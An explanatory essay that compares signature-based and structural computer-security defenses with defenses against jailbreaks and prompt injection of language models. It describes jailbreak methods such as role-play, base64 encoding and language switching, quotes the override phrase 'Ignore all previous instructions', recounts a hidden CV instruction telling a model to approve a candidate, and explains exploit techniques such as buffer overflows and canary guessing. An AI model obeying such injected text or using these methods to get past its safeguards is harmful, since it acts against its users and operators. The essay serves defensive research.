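# Signature-Based and Structural Defenses in Computer Security as a Guide for Jailbreak Research

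## Two kinds of computer defense and the comparison with jailbreaks

In computer security, a signature defense blocks inputs that match stored descriptions of known attacks. Traditional antivirus software, for example, compares files with a list of known viruses, which its vendor has to keep extending. A structural defense changes a system's design so that a whole class of attack becomes impossible or does less damage. Examples include memory-safe programming languages, which stop a program from accessing memory it shouldn't access, and sandboxes, which confine a program to a small part of the computer.

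Developers train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to refuse some requests, including those for help with weapons, but users keep finding wordings that get the help anyway. Several researchers argue that the history of computer security shows which work on this security problem will last. Put simply, they argue that attackers can get past a list of known attacks by varying their attacks, but can't defeat a redesigned system that way.

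### Who attacks whom

A jailbreak is an input that a user writes to get a language model to give help that its developer meant it to refuse. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists examples such as telling the model to play an unscrupulous character, forbidding it to use refusal phrases, and writing the request in an encoding that the model can read but that its safety training did not cover.

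In a prompt injection, a third party plants text in material a model reads, and the text makes the model act against its user or operator. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C describes a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. The recruiter becomes the victim when one candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve him.

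People use the terms "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" inconsistently. Willison (2024), the software developer who named prompt injection, complained that people keep using the term when they mean jailbreaking. NIST's definition of prompt injection also includes a "direct" form, in which the user overrides instructions from the application's designer. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) defines a jailbreak by its goal and target (content that the model's safety training withholds) and an injection by its method (overriding a trusted instruction), so one attack can be both. Under these definitions, a user who makes a shop's support bot recommend a competitor has performed an injection but not a jailbreak.

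The narrower sense, which covers only third parties, is more useful for a comparison with software because it separates two problems for the designer. A designer can try to defend against a third party by sorting text by its source, but this does not help against a jailbreak. According to *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026), the jailbreaking user is authenticated, but the objective fails the test.

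### A signature, and one changed byte

Take a toy virus that shows the word HELLO on the screen and then copies itself into other files. Computers store text as numbers, and in the usual notation those five letters are the bytes

`48 45 4C 4C 4F`

Once an antivirus vendor has caught the virus, it adds this sequence to its list, and its scanner then blocks any file containing it. The virus's author changes the last byte from `4F` to `41`. The new version displays HELLA, spreads exactly as before, and passes the scanner because `48 45 4C 4C 41` is not on the list. The vendor can add this sequence only after somebody has caught the new version, and the author can then evade the scanner again by changing one more byte.

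The vendor would do better to store a piece of the copying routine, which the author cannot change as easily. This makes the next version harder to write, but the vendor still cannot describe an attack until after it has happened.

Marcus Ranum, a firewall designer, called the habit of listing known threats "enumerating badness". Tech for Nonprofits' *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* (2005) reproduces his comparison. A typical antivirus package could detect more than 75,000 viruses, while he had about 30 legitimate programs on his machine, so he thought it was obviously easier to list the programs.

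Among jailbreak defenses, the closest to signature-based detection is a filter that blocks listed words or phrases. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) calls such filters brittle because paraphrasing a request, obfuscating it or spreading it over several turns gets past them. Damianakis and Psounis point out, for prompt injection, that a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read) allows about 10^250 possible texts of 50 tokens, which is too many to list.

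But that number is weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly all of those texts are gibberish and even deliberate attempts mostly fail. Damianakis and Psounis report that only about 2% of the distinct submissions to two public attack competitions achieved their objective. They propose, as a hypothesis for others to test, that working injections rely on six mechanisms. If something similar holds for jailbreaks, a defense that recognizes an attack's strategy rather than its wording could catch attacks with new wording. Safeguard classifiers are an attempt at this. They are models that read another model's inputs, outputs or internal states and block what they classify as harmful. They still learn from examples, so they fall somewhere between the HELLO pattern and a redesign.

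### A structure that cannot mistake a name for a command

Suppose a website asks for a customer's name and shows the balance of the account. The program behind it writes a command in SQL, the language that programs use to query databases, by pasting the name between quotation marks:

`SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = '...'`

A visitor types `tom' or '1'='1` as his name. The command now ends

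`WHERE user_name = 'tom' or '1'='1'`

The quotation mark after `tom` closes the name early, so the database reads the rest as part of the command. Since 1 equals 1 in every row, it returns everyone's balance. This attack is called SQL injection. maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* records that Willison had it in mind when he named prompt injection.

The remedy that web-security guidance puts first, in OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, is the parameterised query, also called a prepared statement:

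`SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = ?`

The programmer writes the command in advance with a placeholder for the name, and the program sends the name separately, so the input cannot change the command. Given the same input, the database searches for a customer whose name is exactly `tom' or '1'='1` and finds none. This defense works even if the programmer has never seen the attack before, and it has no list to update.

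The guarantee is narrow, though. Table names, column names and the sort order cannot go into the gap, so OWASP recommends checking those against a list of permitted values. The query also does not help when a visitor types another customer's valid name and the program never checks whether the visitor may see that account. For such cases OWASP recommends another structural defense, which limits the damage instead of ruling the attack out. Each part of an application gets only the rights it needs, so a login page can read user names and passwords but cannot write them.

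Prepared statements also protect only the programs whose developers use them. MySQL, a widely used database, introduced them in 2004. Twenty years later, CISA and the FBI were still asking manufacturers to adopt them in *Eliminating SQL Injection Vulnerabilities in Software*, after attackers had used SQL injection flaws in a single file-transfer product to hit thousands of organizations. But David C says SQL injection attacks on websites peaked around 2010 and are now rare, which he credits to better defaults and approaches after a decade of breaches.

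A parameterised query settles which text may act as a command, but a jailbreaking user is allowed to give commands. He is more like the visitor who types somebody else's name than the one who types the SQL injection `tom' or '1'='1`, because his input comes through the proper channel and the trouble is what he wants. Structural defenses could still limit the damage, but it is much less clear what a structural defense would have to separate from what to make jailbreaks impossible.

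### What it means for a defense to endure

A contribution to defense should count as enduring if it still reduced harm after attackers had adapted to it. Almost any new defense does well against attacks that weren't designed with it in mind. Only an adaptive attack, whose author knows the defense and aims to beat it, can show whether the benefit depended on surprising attackers. Requiring only that a defense still be in use would be too weak a test, because people go on paying for things that have stopped working, and requiring that it was never beaten would exclude almost everything in security.

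A contribution can pass this test in more than one way, and one is for the mechanism itself to keep working. For example, a database query written in 2004 with a question mark as a placeholder for a user's name still prevents the name from being run as a command, without having needed any maintenance.

The HELLO pattern did not catch HELLA, but a vendor that ships new patterns quickly enough may still protect its customers from most circulating attacks for as long as it keeps doing so. This is called maintained detection, in which the defender continually updates the detection rules or models from newly observed attacks.

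An institution or a shared practice can also last. The CVE system, a public register that gives each known software flaw an identifier, blocks no attack by itself, but it lets everyone who has to fix a flaw refer to the same one. It has outlasted many of the flaws it lists. The register has begun to include flaws in language-model products. Damianakis and Psounis cite CVE numbers for prompt-injection flaws in two Microsoft-owned products, 365 Copilot and GitHub Copilot.

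These claims need different evidence. If antivirus vendors still protect their customers, that supports running such a service, but it isn't evidence that any one signature, or a research paper describing one, has lasting value. Much of the disagreement about jailbreak research seems to be between people who have different kinds of lasting value in mind.

### The fullest version of the comparison

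*Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues, 2025) develops the comparison at greatest length. It focuses on safety fine-tuning, the extra training that teaches an already capable model which requests to refuse. It describes current practice as an arms race in which developers patch each attack without blocking similar ones. Three of the six parallels it draws with computer security bear on jailbreaks.

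One is with memory corruption. In languages such as C, a program may set aside room for a short input and then copy in a longer one without checking. The surplus overwrites whatever lies next in memory, and a skilled attacker can choose it so that the machine ends up running his instructions. Decades of countermeasures have not ended this, the authors say, and the lasting ways out are to write in a memory-safe language or to prove the code correct. They see the same flaw in chatbots. An application's standing instructions, its system prompt, and the user's message reach the model as one string of text, with no strict boundary between them. Their main exhibit is the phrase "Ignore all previous instructions", which they say defeated any system prompt on OpenAI's best models for 22 months, from September 2022 to July 2024. (Their sources for this are an online encyclopedia of memes and a news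 report, so it is better taken as an illustration than as a measurement.)

This parallel is the most vivid of the three but probably the least apt for jailbreaks. Williams-King and colleagues call it a parallel with "prompt injection", by which they mean a user overriding the system prompt, not a third party planting text. Perfectly separating the system prompt from the user message would prevent that, but it would not stop a user from persuading a model with no system prompt to act against its training. Damianakis and Psounis classify that case as a jailbreak, not an injection.

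The second parallel is with the search for zero-day exploits, which are attacks that the defender has never seen and has had no days to prepare for. They cite a 2004 estimate of about 15 to 50 bugs per thousand lines of professional software, and an attacker may need only one. Jailbreaks take even fewer resources to obtain, because bloggers keep lists of working ones and a second language model can generate more, whereas a defense takes research and retraining. They conclude that a defender cannot keep up while attacks need far fewer resources than defenses, and has to change that ratio by investing heavily in advance.

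They support the point with image classifiers, where about 9,000 papers on adversarial attacks produced no satisfactory long-term defense. Those attackers generally had access to the model's parameters. Users of a hosted model don't, because they reach it only through the provider's servers, where the provider can watch what they try. The cost argument is therefore an empirical claim about particular systems at a particular time, and its examples come from 2024 and earlier.

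The last of the three is about security added late. The internet's routing system lets each network announce which addresses it can reach, and its designers did not plan for false announcements, which can divert other people's traffic. Safety fine-tuning also comes late, after the main training, and cannot cover every input the model has already learned to handle. The paper shows this with two small trials. GPT-4o mini refused to say what tools would cut down a stop sign, but did not refuse when the question was sent in base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits. GPT-4o refused a question about breaking into a car in English and again in Japanese, then listed a hammer, a crowbar and a screwdriver when the Japanese version asked for an answer in English.

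Both trials show that refusals depended on the form of a request, but neither shows much harm. The base64 answer began with "definitely" and continued in near-nonsense, and the Japanese sentence was about wrecking a car, not breaking into one. The routing example also slightly weakens the paper's conclusion. The paper concedes that one can build a secure layer on top of the insecure network without an expensive redesign, and a provider that puts safeguard classifiers around a hosted model does something similar.

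They therefore predict that attackers will keep winning until developers create more principled defenses, meaning designs that carry guarantees. Ideally these guarantees would be mathematical, because a theorem stays true however clever the opponent is. They admit that the things one would most like to prove something about, such as human intentions, are hard to formalize.

The position paper offers analogies and worked examples but no new measurements, and it does not define what it would mean for attackers to stop winning. If a single successful jailbreak counts as a win, the prediction is almost impossible to refute. It is a bold claim if winning means getting as much harmful help as attackers would without the defense, and a service that keeps most attackers out most of the time would then be evidence against it.

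The rival views differ over which part of the argument fails. One is that detection is good enough if it is kept up to date. Errata Security's *Why the "Penetrate and Patch" idea is not only great* (2008), a reply to Ranum, set a precedent for this view by calling the endless finding and fixing of flaws essential. Another, which David C argues in the case of prompt injection, is that the comparison is misleading because a language model has no boundary between instructions and data for a designer to enforce. A third is that institutions outlast techniques, so computer security's ways of reporting and recording flaws may be the most lasting thing jailbreak researchers can borrow from it.

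## What became of signature antivirus

Analysts at early antivirus firms could study viruses one at a time. According to the security news site Krebs on Security (2014), most firms had a couple of people who took new specimens apart, wrote reports on them and shipped signatures to customers. The customer's scanner searched each file for the byte sequences on its list, as in the HELLO example. It could also compute a hash of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the file changes, and look that up. This worked tolerably until new malware (malicious software of any kind, including viruses) began to arrive faster than analysts could take it apart.

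### Why every copy looked new

The author of the HELLO virus had to change its bytes by hand, but encryption can change them automatically. Suppose he adds 1 to every byte. `48 45 4C 4C 4F` becomes `49 46 4D 4D 50`, which matches no existing signature, and a short decoder at the front of the file subtracts the 1 when the program starts. The next copy adds 2, which gives `4A 47 4E 4E 51`. Real viruses use better ciphers, but the decoder itself has to stay unencrypted, so vendors wrote signatures for decoders. A polymorphic virus evades those signatures by also rewriting its decoder each time it copies itself. Two copies that behave identically may then have no long run of bytes in common.

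Criminals who can't write such a virus can pay for the same effect. A packer compresses or encrypts a finished program and adds code that unpacks it when it runs. Krebs on Security describes "crypting" services that scan a customer's malware with all the antivirus products on the market, disguise it, and repeat until none detects it. In the most sophisticated operations, a bot fetches the malware at intervals the customer chooses and puts a newly disguised version back on the customer's server. The site warned that antivirus would very likely miss such a file in the first 12 to 24 hours of a spam campaign, but gave no measurement.

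Attackers could do this because they could get copies of the scanners and test against them in private as often as they liked. They didn't need a result as general as Cohen's proof that no program can detect every virus. Users of a hosted model can't get a copy of the provider's filters, so this part of the history is a better guide to defenses that attackers can download.

Li, Roundy and colleagues measured how common one-off malware files had become in *Large-Scale Identification of Malicious Singleton Files*, using data that users of Symantec's Norton software had agreed to share. In 2012, 75% of known malware files appeared on only one machine, and by 2015 the share was 86%. A signature that matches only one such file comes too late for that machine and protects no others. But of the 800 malware families the team examined, 60% used no one-off files. Another 31% used only one-off files,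 and those families produced over 80% of the one-off malware. Even a simple list of known files could still stop the other families once somebody had caught a copy.

If most malicious files appear on a single machine, daily counts of new malware files mainly reflect how often criminals run their packing tools and are a poor guide to how many attacks there are. *Malware*, a statistics page from the German test institute AV-TEST, gives over 450,000 new malicious and potentially unwanted programs a day, about six times the total that Ranum's typical antivirus package could detect in 2005. AV-TEST was already giving that figure in July 2022. Security Affairs relayed an AV-TEST count of over 390,000 a day for 2014, and AV-TEST's *Heightened Threat Scenario* gave 376,639 a day for 2018. Daily Guardian's *The number of the year* reports that the antivirus vendor Kaspersky counted 500,000 malicious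 files a day in 2025. The definitions may differ, but growth over a decade looks modest.

### How long attacks went unnoticed

Signatures are weakest against zero-day attacks, because nobody yet has a sample from which to write one. In *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, Bilge and Dumitras (2013) recount a study first presented in 2012 that measured how long such attacks lasted. They started with publicly known software flaws and looked up which malware Symantec had linked to each one. They collected the hashes of the files involved from detections on customers' machines. Then they searched the download records of 11 million machines, covering about 300 million distinct files, for the earliest appearance of each hash. If somebody had downloaded the file before the flaw became public, it was a zero-day attack, identified with a signature written later.

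Bilge and Dumitras found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure. Nobody had previously reported zero-day attacks on 11 of them. The attacks had been running for between 19 days and 30 months when the flaws became public, with an average of 312 days. They call these durations lower bounds because an attack may have begun before their records did. They also warn that Symantec's customers may not be typical of all computer users.

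Most of these attacks were small, even with ten months and no signature to stop them. Fifteen of the 18 flaws led to attacks on fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million machines. The Conficker worm was an exception, infecting about 370,000 machines over more than two months before anyone detected it. Imitators came after disclosure, when the number of new malware variants exploiting a flaw rose by between 183 and 85,000 a day. By then vendors had something to write signatures for. Signature antivirus therefore did little for the early, mostly targeted victims of a new attack, but it could do more for the much larger number of people whom imitators attacked later.

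Antivirus engines also change their verdicts on a file after its first day. In *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues had 65 engines rescan 14,423 Windows program files daily for over a year. The files had all been first submitted on 31 August 2018 to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with dozens of antivirus engines. At least one engine changed its verdict on about 91% of the files after the first 50 days. Much of this was noise, since more than half of the changes were reversed the next day, but engine updates were the main cause of changes. *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time* (2022) cites earlier research in which vendors changed verdicts especially to correct missed malware.

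A scan on the first day therefore tends to understate what the same product detects a month later. Yet 104 of the 115 academic papers that Zhu and colleagues surveyed used a single snapshot of VirusTotal's results. VirusTotal's engines also differ from the versions that vendors sell for desktop computers, so neither an early nor a late scan measures the protection a customer gets.

### The "death" of antivirus in 2014

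In May 2014 Brian Dye, a senior vice president at Symantec, the largest seller of antivirus software, told the *Wall Street Journal* that antivirus "is dead". Given the commercial background described in *No, anti-virus software isn't dead (yet)* (Hackett, 2014), the remark seems to reflect a change of product line more than an admission that antivirus had failed. Antivirus still brought in more than 40% of Symantec's revenue, but that revenue was falling, and Dye said the company did not think of antivirus as a moneymaker. Symantec announced two new paid services for businesses at about the same time. Dye later told Hackett that he had meant antivirus was not enough by itself.

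Another Symantec manager told Lemos (2014), in *Symantec Adding Defenses, Not Ditching Endpoint Security*, much the same thing, and that signature scanning had become an unprofitable commodity that customers could get free. A company has good reason to disparage a product that its competitors give away, so Dye's remark is better evidence about the price of signature scanning than about how well it detects malware.

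The detection figure that went with it is no more helpful, because news reports differ on what it measured. Hackett reports Dye's estimate that traditional security methods caught more than 45% of threats. The Independent's *'Antivirus is dead' says maker of Norton software suite* gives 45% as the share of cyberattacks that Symantec's own software caught, while PBS reported that antivirus programs in general let through about 55% of attacks. None of the reports specifies which attacks Symantec counted or over what period. PBS also cited RedSocks, a Dutch malware-detection firm, which found that antivirus had missed more than 25% of malicious files in the first three months of 2014. That is about half of Dye's miss rate, and RedSocks also stood to gain if antivirus looked weak. The 45% is best treated as an executive's estimate that outsiders could not check.

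However, Lemos cites a Microsoft figure that favors antivirus. In the second half of 2012, computers with no antivirus or an outdated version were 5.5 times as likely to be infected as patched computers with current security software. The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference was due to antivirus, because the protected computers were also patched, and people who keep their software up to date are probably careful about other things too.

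### What vendors put behind the signatures

Symantec could call signatures obsolete and keep selling them because its products already had several other defenses. Vendors had long since added heuristics, rules that flag a file for resembling earlier malware even when no signature matches it exactly. They also added cloud reputation, in which the scanner sends a file's hash to the vendor's servers and gets back a score based partly on how many other customers have the file. The variation that helps polymorphic malware evade signatures makes it look suspicious to this system, because no other customer has the same file.

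Many harmless files are also unique. Li and colleagues found 80 harmless one-off files for every malicious one. For example, Microsoft's .NET framework compiles programs separately on each machine, and some products write a serial number into their own files. Reputation methods also can't classify a file until it has appeared in several places, and most malware files appear in only one. Li and colleagues instead trained a classifier on properties of the file itself, such as its size, its structure and the Windows functions it calls. After they filtered out the obviously harmless files, the classifier caught 92% of the remaining malicious one-offs with a false-alarm rate of 1.4%, even though they did not try to unpack the files.

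Behaviour monitoring instead watches what a program does while it runs. This should be harder to evade, since a virus can change its bytes much more easily than it can stop copying itself. *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (Kaya, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes how vendors combine the methods. Signatures and lists of known files come first, because their matches are rarely wrong. Learned models then examine the file without running it, and behaviour monitoring handles whatever is still undecided. When a new malware family gets past the early checks, the vendor can add signatures or retrain its models so that those checks catch it next time.

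Kaya and colleagues tested three published methods for the last of these jobs. In sandbox tests, where researchers run programs on an isolated machine and record what they do, the methods caught about 95% of malware while flagging 1% of harmless programs. The team then used about a million recordings of 26,000 programs from real customers' machines. At the same false-alarm rate, models trained on sandbox recordings caught about 17% of the malware, and those trained on recordings from real machines caught about 49%. The team's own improvements raised these rates to 22% and 52%. One reason for the gap is that much malware shuts down when it detects a sandbox, so the models had learned to treat very short recordings as a sign of malware, which does not hold on customers' machines.

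Those are poor results, but they aren't the detection rates of whole products. The models came from research papers, and all the malware in the customer recordings had already got past a vendor's defenses. Suppose the earlier checks stop 95% of malicious programs. A final check that catches half of the rest would raise the total to 97.5%.

Tests of complete products give much higher figures. AVLab's *Recent Results in January 2026* (2026) reports that 12 products blocked, on average, 100% of 334 malware samples gathered from the internet. The sample is small enough that a product that misses one file in 300 would have about a one-in-three chance of a perfect score. AVLab's *Advanced In-The-Wild Malware Test* (2026) adds that several products, especially those for businesses, did not run with their standard settings. Still, products that had stopped working would be unlikely to score this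 well.

Individual signatures mostly stop reducing harm soon after attackers adapt, but antivirus services, which keep updating their detection, still seem to reduce it. Criminals pay crypting services to get malware past scanners, which they would have no reason to do if the scanners stopped nothing. If jailbreaks follow the same course, a system for collecting new ones and retraining on them could stay useful for years.

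### Ten malicious sessions in a million

A detector that catches nearly every attack can be useless if it raises too many false alarms. Axelsson made this argument in 2000 about intrusion detection software, which watches a computer or network for signs of a break-in.

A hypothetical company's network handles one million sessions a day, ten of them malicious. Its detector flags 99% of malicious sessions and only 0.1% of harmless ones.

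| | Sessions | Share flagged | Alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious | 10 | 99% | 9.9 |
| Harmless | 999,990 | 0.1% | about 1,000 |

The chance that a given alarm is real is 9.9 / (9.9 + 1,000), or about 1%. Improving detection from 99% to 100% would add only a tenth of a true alarm a day. To make about half of the alarms real, the company would have to cut the false-alarm rate a hundredfold, to 0.001%. People tend to overlook this because they focus on the test's accuracy and forget how rare its target is, a mistake psychologists call the base-rate fallacy.

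Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, assumed a small installation with a million log entries a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten entries. If the detector catches every intrusion and wrongly flags one harmless entry in 100,000, two-thirds of its alarms are real. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, only about 2% are real. He had no experiments on security staff, but studies of plant operators suggested to him that most people stop trusting a device well before half of its alarms are false.

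The argument helps explain why vendors kept signatures and put them first, because an exact match with known malware is rarely a mistake. It also shows why Li and colleagues filtered out obviously harmless files before using their classifier. Without that filter, there would be 80 harmless one-off files for each malicious one, and a 1.4% false-alarm rate would make more than half of the alarms false.

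But the argument is weaker against a chain of detectors than against one. In the example, the first detector flags about 1,010 sessions, of which 1% are malicious, a thousand times the original share. A second detector with the same accuracy would reduce these to about ten true alarms and one false one. This assumes that the two detectors make their mistakes independently, which is optimistic, since an unusual session that triggers one will often trigger the other. Axelsson also assumed that a security officer would investigate each alarm. When software blocks things automatically, false alarms instead harm users by stopping their harmless programs. The same trade-off applies to safeguard classifiers if most of the requests they screen are harmless.

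Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, revisited Axelsson's problem and argued that researchers should analyse false alarms as closely as they do correct detections.

False alarms were also one reason so few organizations used anomaly detection, which learns what normal activity looks like and flags departures from it. Because it doesn't rely on descriptions of known attacks, as signatures do, it should in principle catch attacks that nobody has seen before. Sommer and Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, asked why it was so rare in practice after years of academic work. They argued that machine learning is better at recognizing things similar to its training examples than at finding something truly new. Network traffic also varies so much that most unusual activity is harmless. A shop loses very little by recommending the wrong book,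 but each false alarm takes up the time of an analyst, who has to work out whether the unusual activity matters.

Their objection applies less to the learned classifiers in antivirus products, which train on examples of both malicious and harmless programs. But someone has to keep supplying those classifiers with newly caught malware, which anomaly detection was meant to make unnecessary.

### Attacks missing from the record

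Each of these detection rates depends on the mix of programs tested as well as on the detector. When Kaya and colleagues changed only that mix, to resemble the harder cases that reach behaviour monitoring in practice, detection by the sandbox-trained models fell from 95% to about 60%. That drop does not include the effect of any differences between sandboxes and real machines. AVLab's 100% and Dye's 45% could therefore both be accurate, for different collections of attacks.

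A larger problem is that no collection includes attacks nobody has noticed. Bilge and Dumitras's method could find a zero-day attack only if Symantec later wrote a signature for the malware. Each year it missed about eight zero-day flaws that Symantec's analysts had found in other ways, and the number that both missed is unknown. To get malware that was new to the engines but certainly malicious, Zhu and colleagues disguised four known ransomware programs. This tests how well engines detect new disguises, but not new kinds of malware. AV-TEST also warns in *Cyber incidents for the year 2025 in numbers* (2026) that its counts may not include every incident.

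Detection rates look better than they are because they leave out attacks that nobody noticed. But the record also leaves out attacks that criminals never launched because they expected a scanner to catch them, and those would count in favour of antivirus. Without an estimate of either number, we can use the history to support the claim that up-to-date detection still stops a lot of known malware, but we can't use it to work out what share of all attacks it stops.

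## What became of memory-safe languages, exploit mitigations and sandboxes

Antivirus vendors try to recognize malicious programs. Other defenders work on flaws that let an attacker take over legitimate programs, and many of the most serious flaws involve memory. According to *Do we still need canaries in the coal mine* (2024), such flaws have been known for more than half a century, and Microsoft and Google still attribute up to 70% of the vulnerabilities in their products to them. Developers can remove these flaws, make them harder to exploit, or limit what an attacker gains by exploiting one.

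### Eight bytes for a name

Suppose a program written in C asks for a name and sets aside eight bytes of memory for it. Next to them it keeps a return address, which tells the processor where to continue once it has dealt with the name. In simplified form, this part of memory looks like this:

`[ 8 bytes for the name ][ 8-byte return address ]`

A visitor who types TOM stays within the eight bytes, but an attacker types 16 characters. C does not check the length, so the last eight characters overwrite the return address, and the processor jumps to the address they encode. This is a buffer overflow. In the classic attack, a longer input also contains machine code, and the new return address points to it, so the program runs the attacker's code.

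A memory-safe language prevents buffer overflows with a bounds check. The program records each buffer's length and checks every write against it. An attempt to write a ninth byte into an eight-byte buffer stops the program. The attacker can still crash it, which may matter for a server, but can't choose what the program does next.

Bounds checks don't help with a use-after-free flaw, in which a program gives a piece of memory back to the system and then keeps using it. If an attacker can get data stored there, the program will treat that data as its own. Java avoids this with a garbage collector, which frees memory only when nothing in the program refers to it, but the collector takes time and can make the program pause.

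Rust, a newer language that Google uses for low-level parts of its Android phone system, uses ownership rules instead. Each piece of data has one owner, usually a variable, and Rust frees the memory when the owner goes out of scope. Other parts of the program can borrow the data, but no borrowed reference may outlast the owner, and while one part is changing the data, no other part may hold a reference to it. The compiler, which translates the program into machine code, rejects code that breaks these rules, and its checks don't rely on information about particular attacks.

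### Android's falling count

Google began to prioritise memory-safe languages for new Android code around 2019. Android had 223 memory-safety flaws that year, according to Dark Reading's *Memory-Safe Code Adoption Has Made Android Safer* (2024). Google (2024) had counted 27 by September 2024 and projected 36 for the full year. These flaws fell from 76% of all Android vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, and Google's *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that they fell below 20% in 2025.

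These figures count reported vulnerabilities in Google's own code and in the open-source code that Android includes. They don't include undiscovered flaws or count attacks. Google compiled the figures itself, in posts recommending its approach to others.

A falling share of memory flaws does not by itself show that there are fewer of them, because the share would also fall if their number stayed at 223 and researchers found more flaws of other kinds. In 2023 the share kept falling although the number of memory flaws rose slightly, which Google attributed to an unusually large number of reports. An increase in other flaws probably explains part of the longer decline too. If the shares and the counts cover the same flaws, Android had about 70 other vulnerabilities in 2019 and about 114 in 2024. If that number had stayed at 70, the share of memory flaws would have fallen only to 34%.

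The drop from 223 to 36 is much better evidence. It is too large to be an artifact of the percentages, and the rise in other flaws suggests that researchers had not stopped looking.

But most of Android's code was still in memory-unsafe languages in 2024, so it isn't obvious why the number fell so far. Google's explanation is that vulnerabilities have a half-life. Developers gradually find and fix the flaws in old code, so most of the remaining ones are in code that is new or recently changed. If a flaw survives for 2.5 years on average and the survival times follow an exponential distribution, the fraction left after *t* years is

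`e^(-t/2.5)`

After five years, the fraction of flaws remaining is e^(-2), or about 14%, so five-year-old code has about 7.4 times fewer flaws per line than new code. A 2022 study of open-source software found longer flaw lifetimes, from which Google calculates a factor of 3.4. Either way, developers can eliminate the main source of flaws by writing new code in a safe language, without rewriting old code, whose flaws become fewer as people fix them.

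Google simulated a codebase that doubles every six years and takes ten years to switch its new code to safe languages. In the simulation, the number of memory flaws fell sharply even though the amount of unsafe code grew. Android's real decline was steeper, and Google thinks its efforts to make the old code safer may have contributed. Safe languages therefore can't account for the whole decline, but they probably account for most of it, since the decline followed the change in new code, as expected from the half-life argument.

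Android got most of the benefit of memory-safe languages without rewriting most of its old code. This partly answers a common objection, raised in Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026), that eliminating memory flaws often means rewriting large amounts of C and C++, which can be expensive and take years.

### One flaw in five million lines

Vander Stoep also compares the rate of memory-safety flaws in Rust with the rate in C and C++. Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly five million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. Its historical figure for C and C++ is about 1,000 per million lines. He describes the difference as a more than thousandfold reduction.

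The estimate rests on a single flaw, but the difference would still be large if Google was lucky. If five million lines of Rust would normally yield five flaws, the density would be one per million lines, a thousandth of the figure for C and C++. A more serious problem is that much of the Rust code is new, so people have had less time to find its flaws. If flaws take 2.5 years to surface on average, perhaps more than half are still hidden, but 999 in 1,000 is hard to believe. Developers may also use Rust for different kinds of work. These problems make the exact factor unreliable, but the reduction is probably very large.

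The one flaw was a buffer overflow in CrabbyAVIF, a library for decoding images. Rust's compiler can't check everything an operating system has to do, such as controlling hardware or calling code written in C, so programmers can mark a block of code as `unsafe` and take responsibility for it. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in such blocks, and the overflow was in unsafe code. Google fixed the flaw before any public release, but gave it a CVE number, CVE-2025-48530, to make sure the fix got priority.

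Android's default memory allocator, Scudo, would have stopped attackers from exploiting the flaw anyway. Scudo, which assigns memory to programs, surrounds large blocks with guard pages that no program may write to. The overflow hit a guard page and crashed the program instead of silently overwriting other data. Phone makers don't have to use Scudo, though Google is trying to make it mandatory. Google also found that its crash reports didn't clearly identify the overflow as the cause, which slowed its response.

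### Defenses that leave the flaw in place

Scudo's guard pages are an exploit mitigation, which leaves flaws in place but makes them harder to exploit. Mitigations don't fit well into the division between signature and structural defenses. Unlike a virus signature, a mitigation doesn't describe a known attack or need an update for each new one, but it also doesn't make the whole class of attack impossible.

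The eight-byte name can show how the main ones work. A stack canary is a secret number that the compiler places in front of the return address:

`[ 8 bytes for the name ][ canary ][ return address ]`

An input that overflows as far as the return address also changes the canary, a number the program checks before it uses that address. If the number has changed, the program stops. *Shining Light On Shadow Stacks* (2018) cites a 1998 paper on StackGuard, an early version of this defense.

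*Protecting the stack with PACed canaries* (Nyman, 2019) notes that attackers can get around canaries by reading a canary's value through another flaw or by guessing it. Guessing an eight-byte canary would take up to 2^64 attempts if the attacker had to guess all the bytes at once. But some servers replace a crashed process with a new one that has the same canary. The attacker can then overwrite only the first byte, try up to 256 values until the process survives, and move on to the next byte. This takes at most 8 × 256 = 2,048 attempts.

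Another mitigation makes the memory that holds the name non-executable, so the processor won't run anything stored there, including machine code that an attacker has typed in. *Control-Flow Hijacking* credits this measure with eradicating code injection.

Attackers responded by using code already in the program. They can point the return address at a useful function in the standard C library, or chain together short fragments of existing code, a technique called return-oriented programming. *Security Mitigations for Return-Oriented Programming Attacks* (2010) describes how this technique got past non-executable memory and how Microsoft used address randomisation against it.

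With address randomisation, the operating system loads the program and its libraries at unpredictable locations, so the attacker doesn't know which address to write. However, if a flaw reveals one address in a library, the attacker may be able to work out where the rest of the library is. Randomisation therefore protects a program only while the layout stays secret, and a canary similarly depends on its value staying secret.

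Control-flow integrity works out in advance which jumps between parts of a program are legitimate and blocks all others, so it doesn't rely on a secret in this way. In the example, it could stop the function that reads the name from returning to an arbitrary fragment elsewhere. But Burow (2016) explains in *Control-Flow Integrity* that no analysis can work out the legitimate jumps exactly. In practice, the allowed jumps include some that the program would never normally make, which an attacker may still be able to use.

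Even a perfect list would not stop every attack. Suppose the bytes after the name record whether the visitor is an administrator. An attacker who changes this value from 0 to 1 gets administrator rights, even though the program makes only legitimate jumps. *Exploitation Techniques for Data-Oriented Attacks* treats such attacks as a separate type and concludes that available defenses can prevent most attacks that redirect a program.

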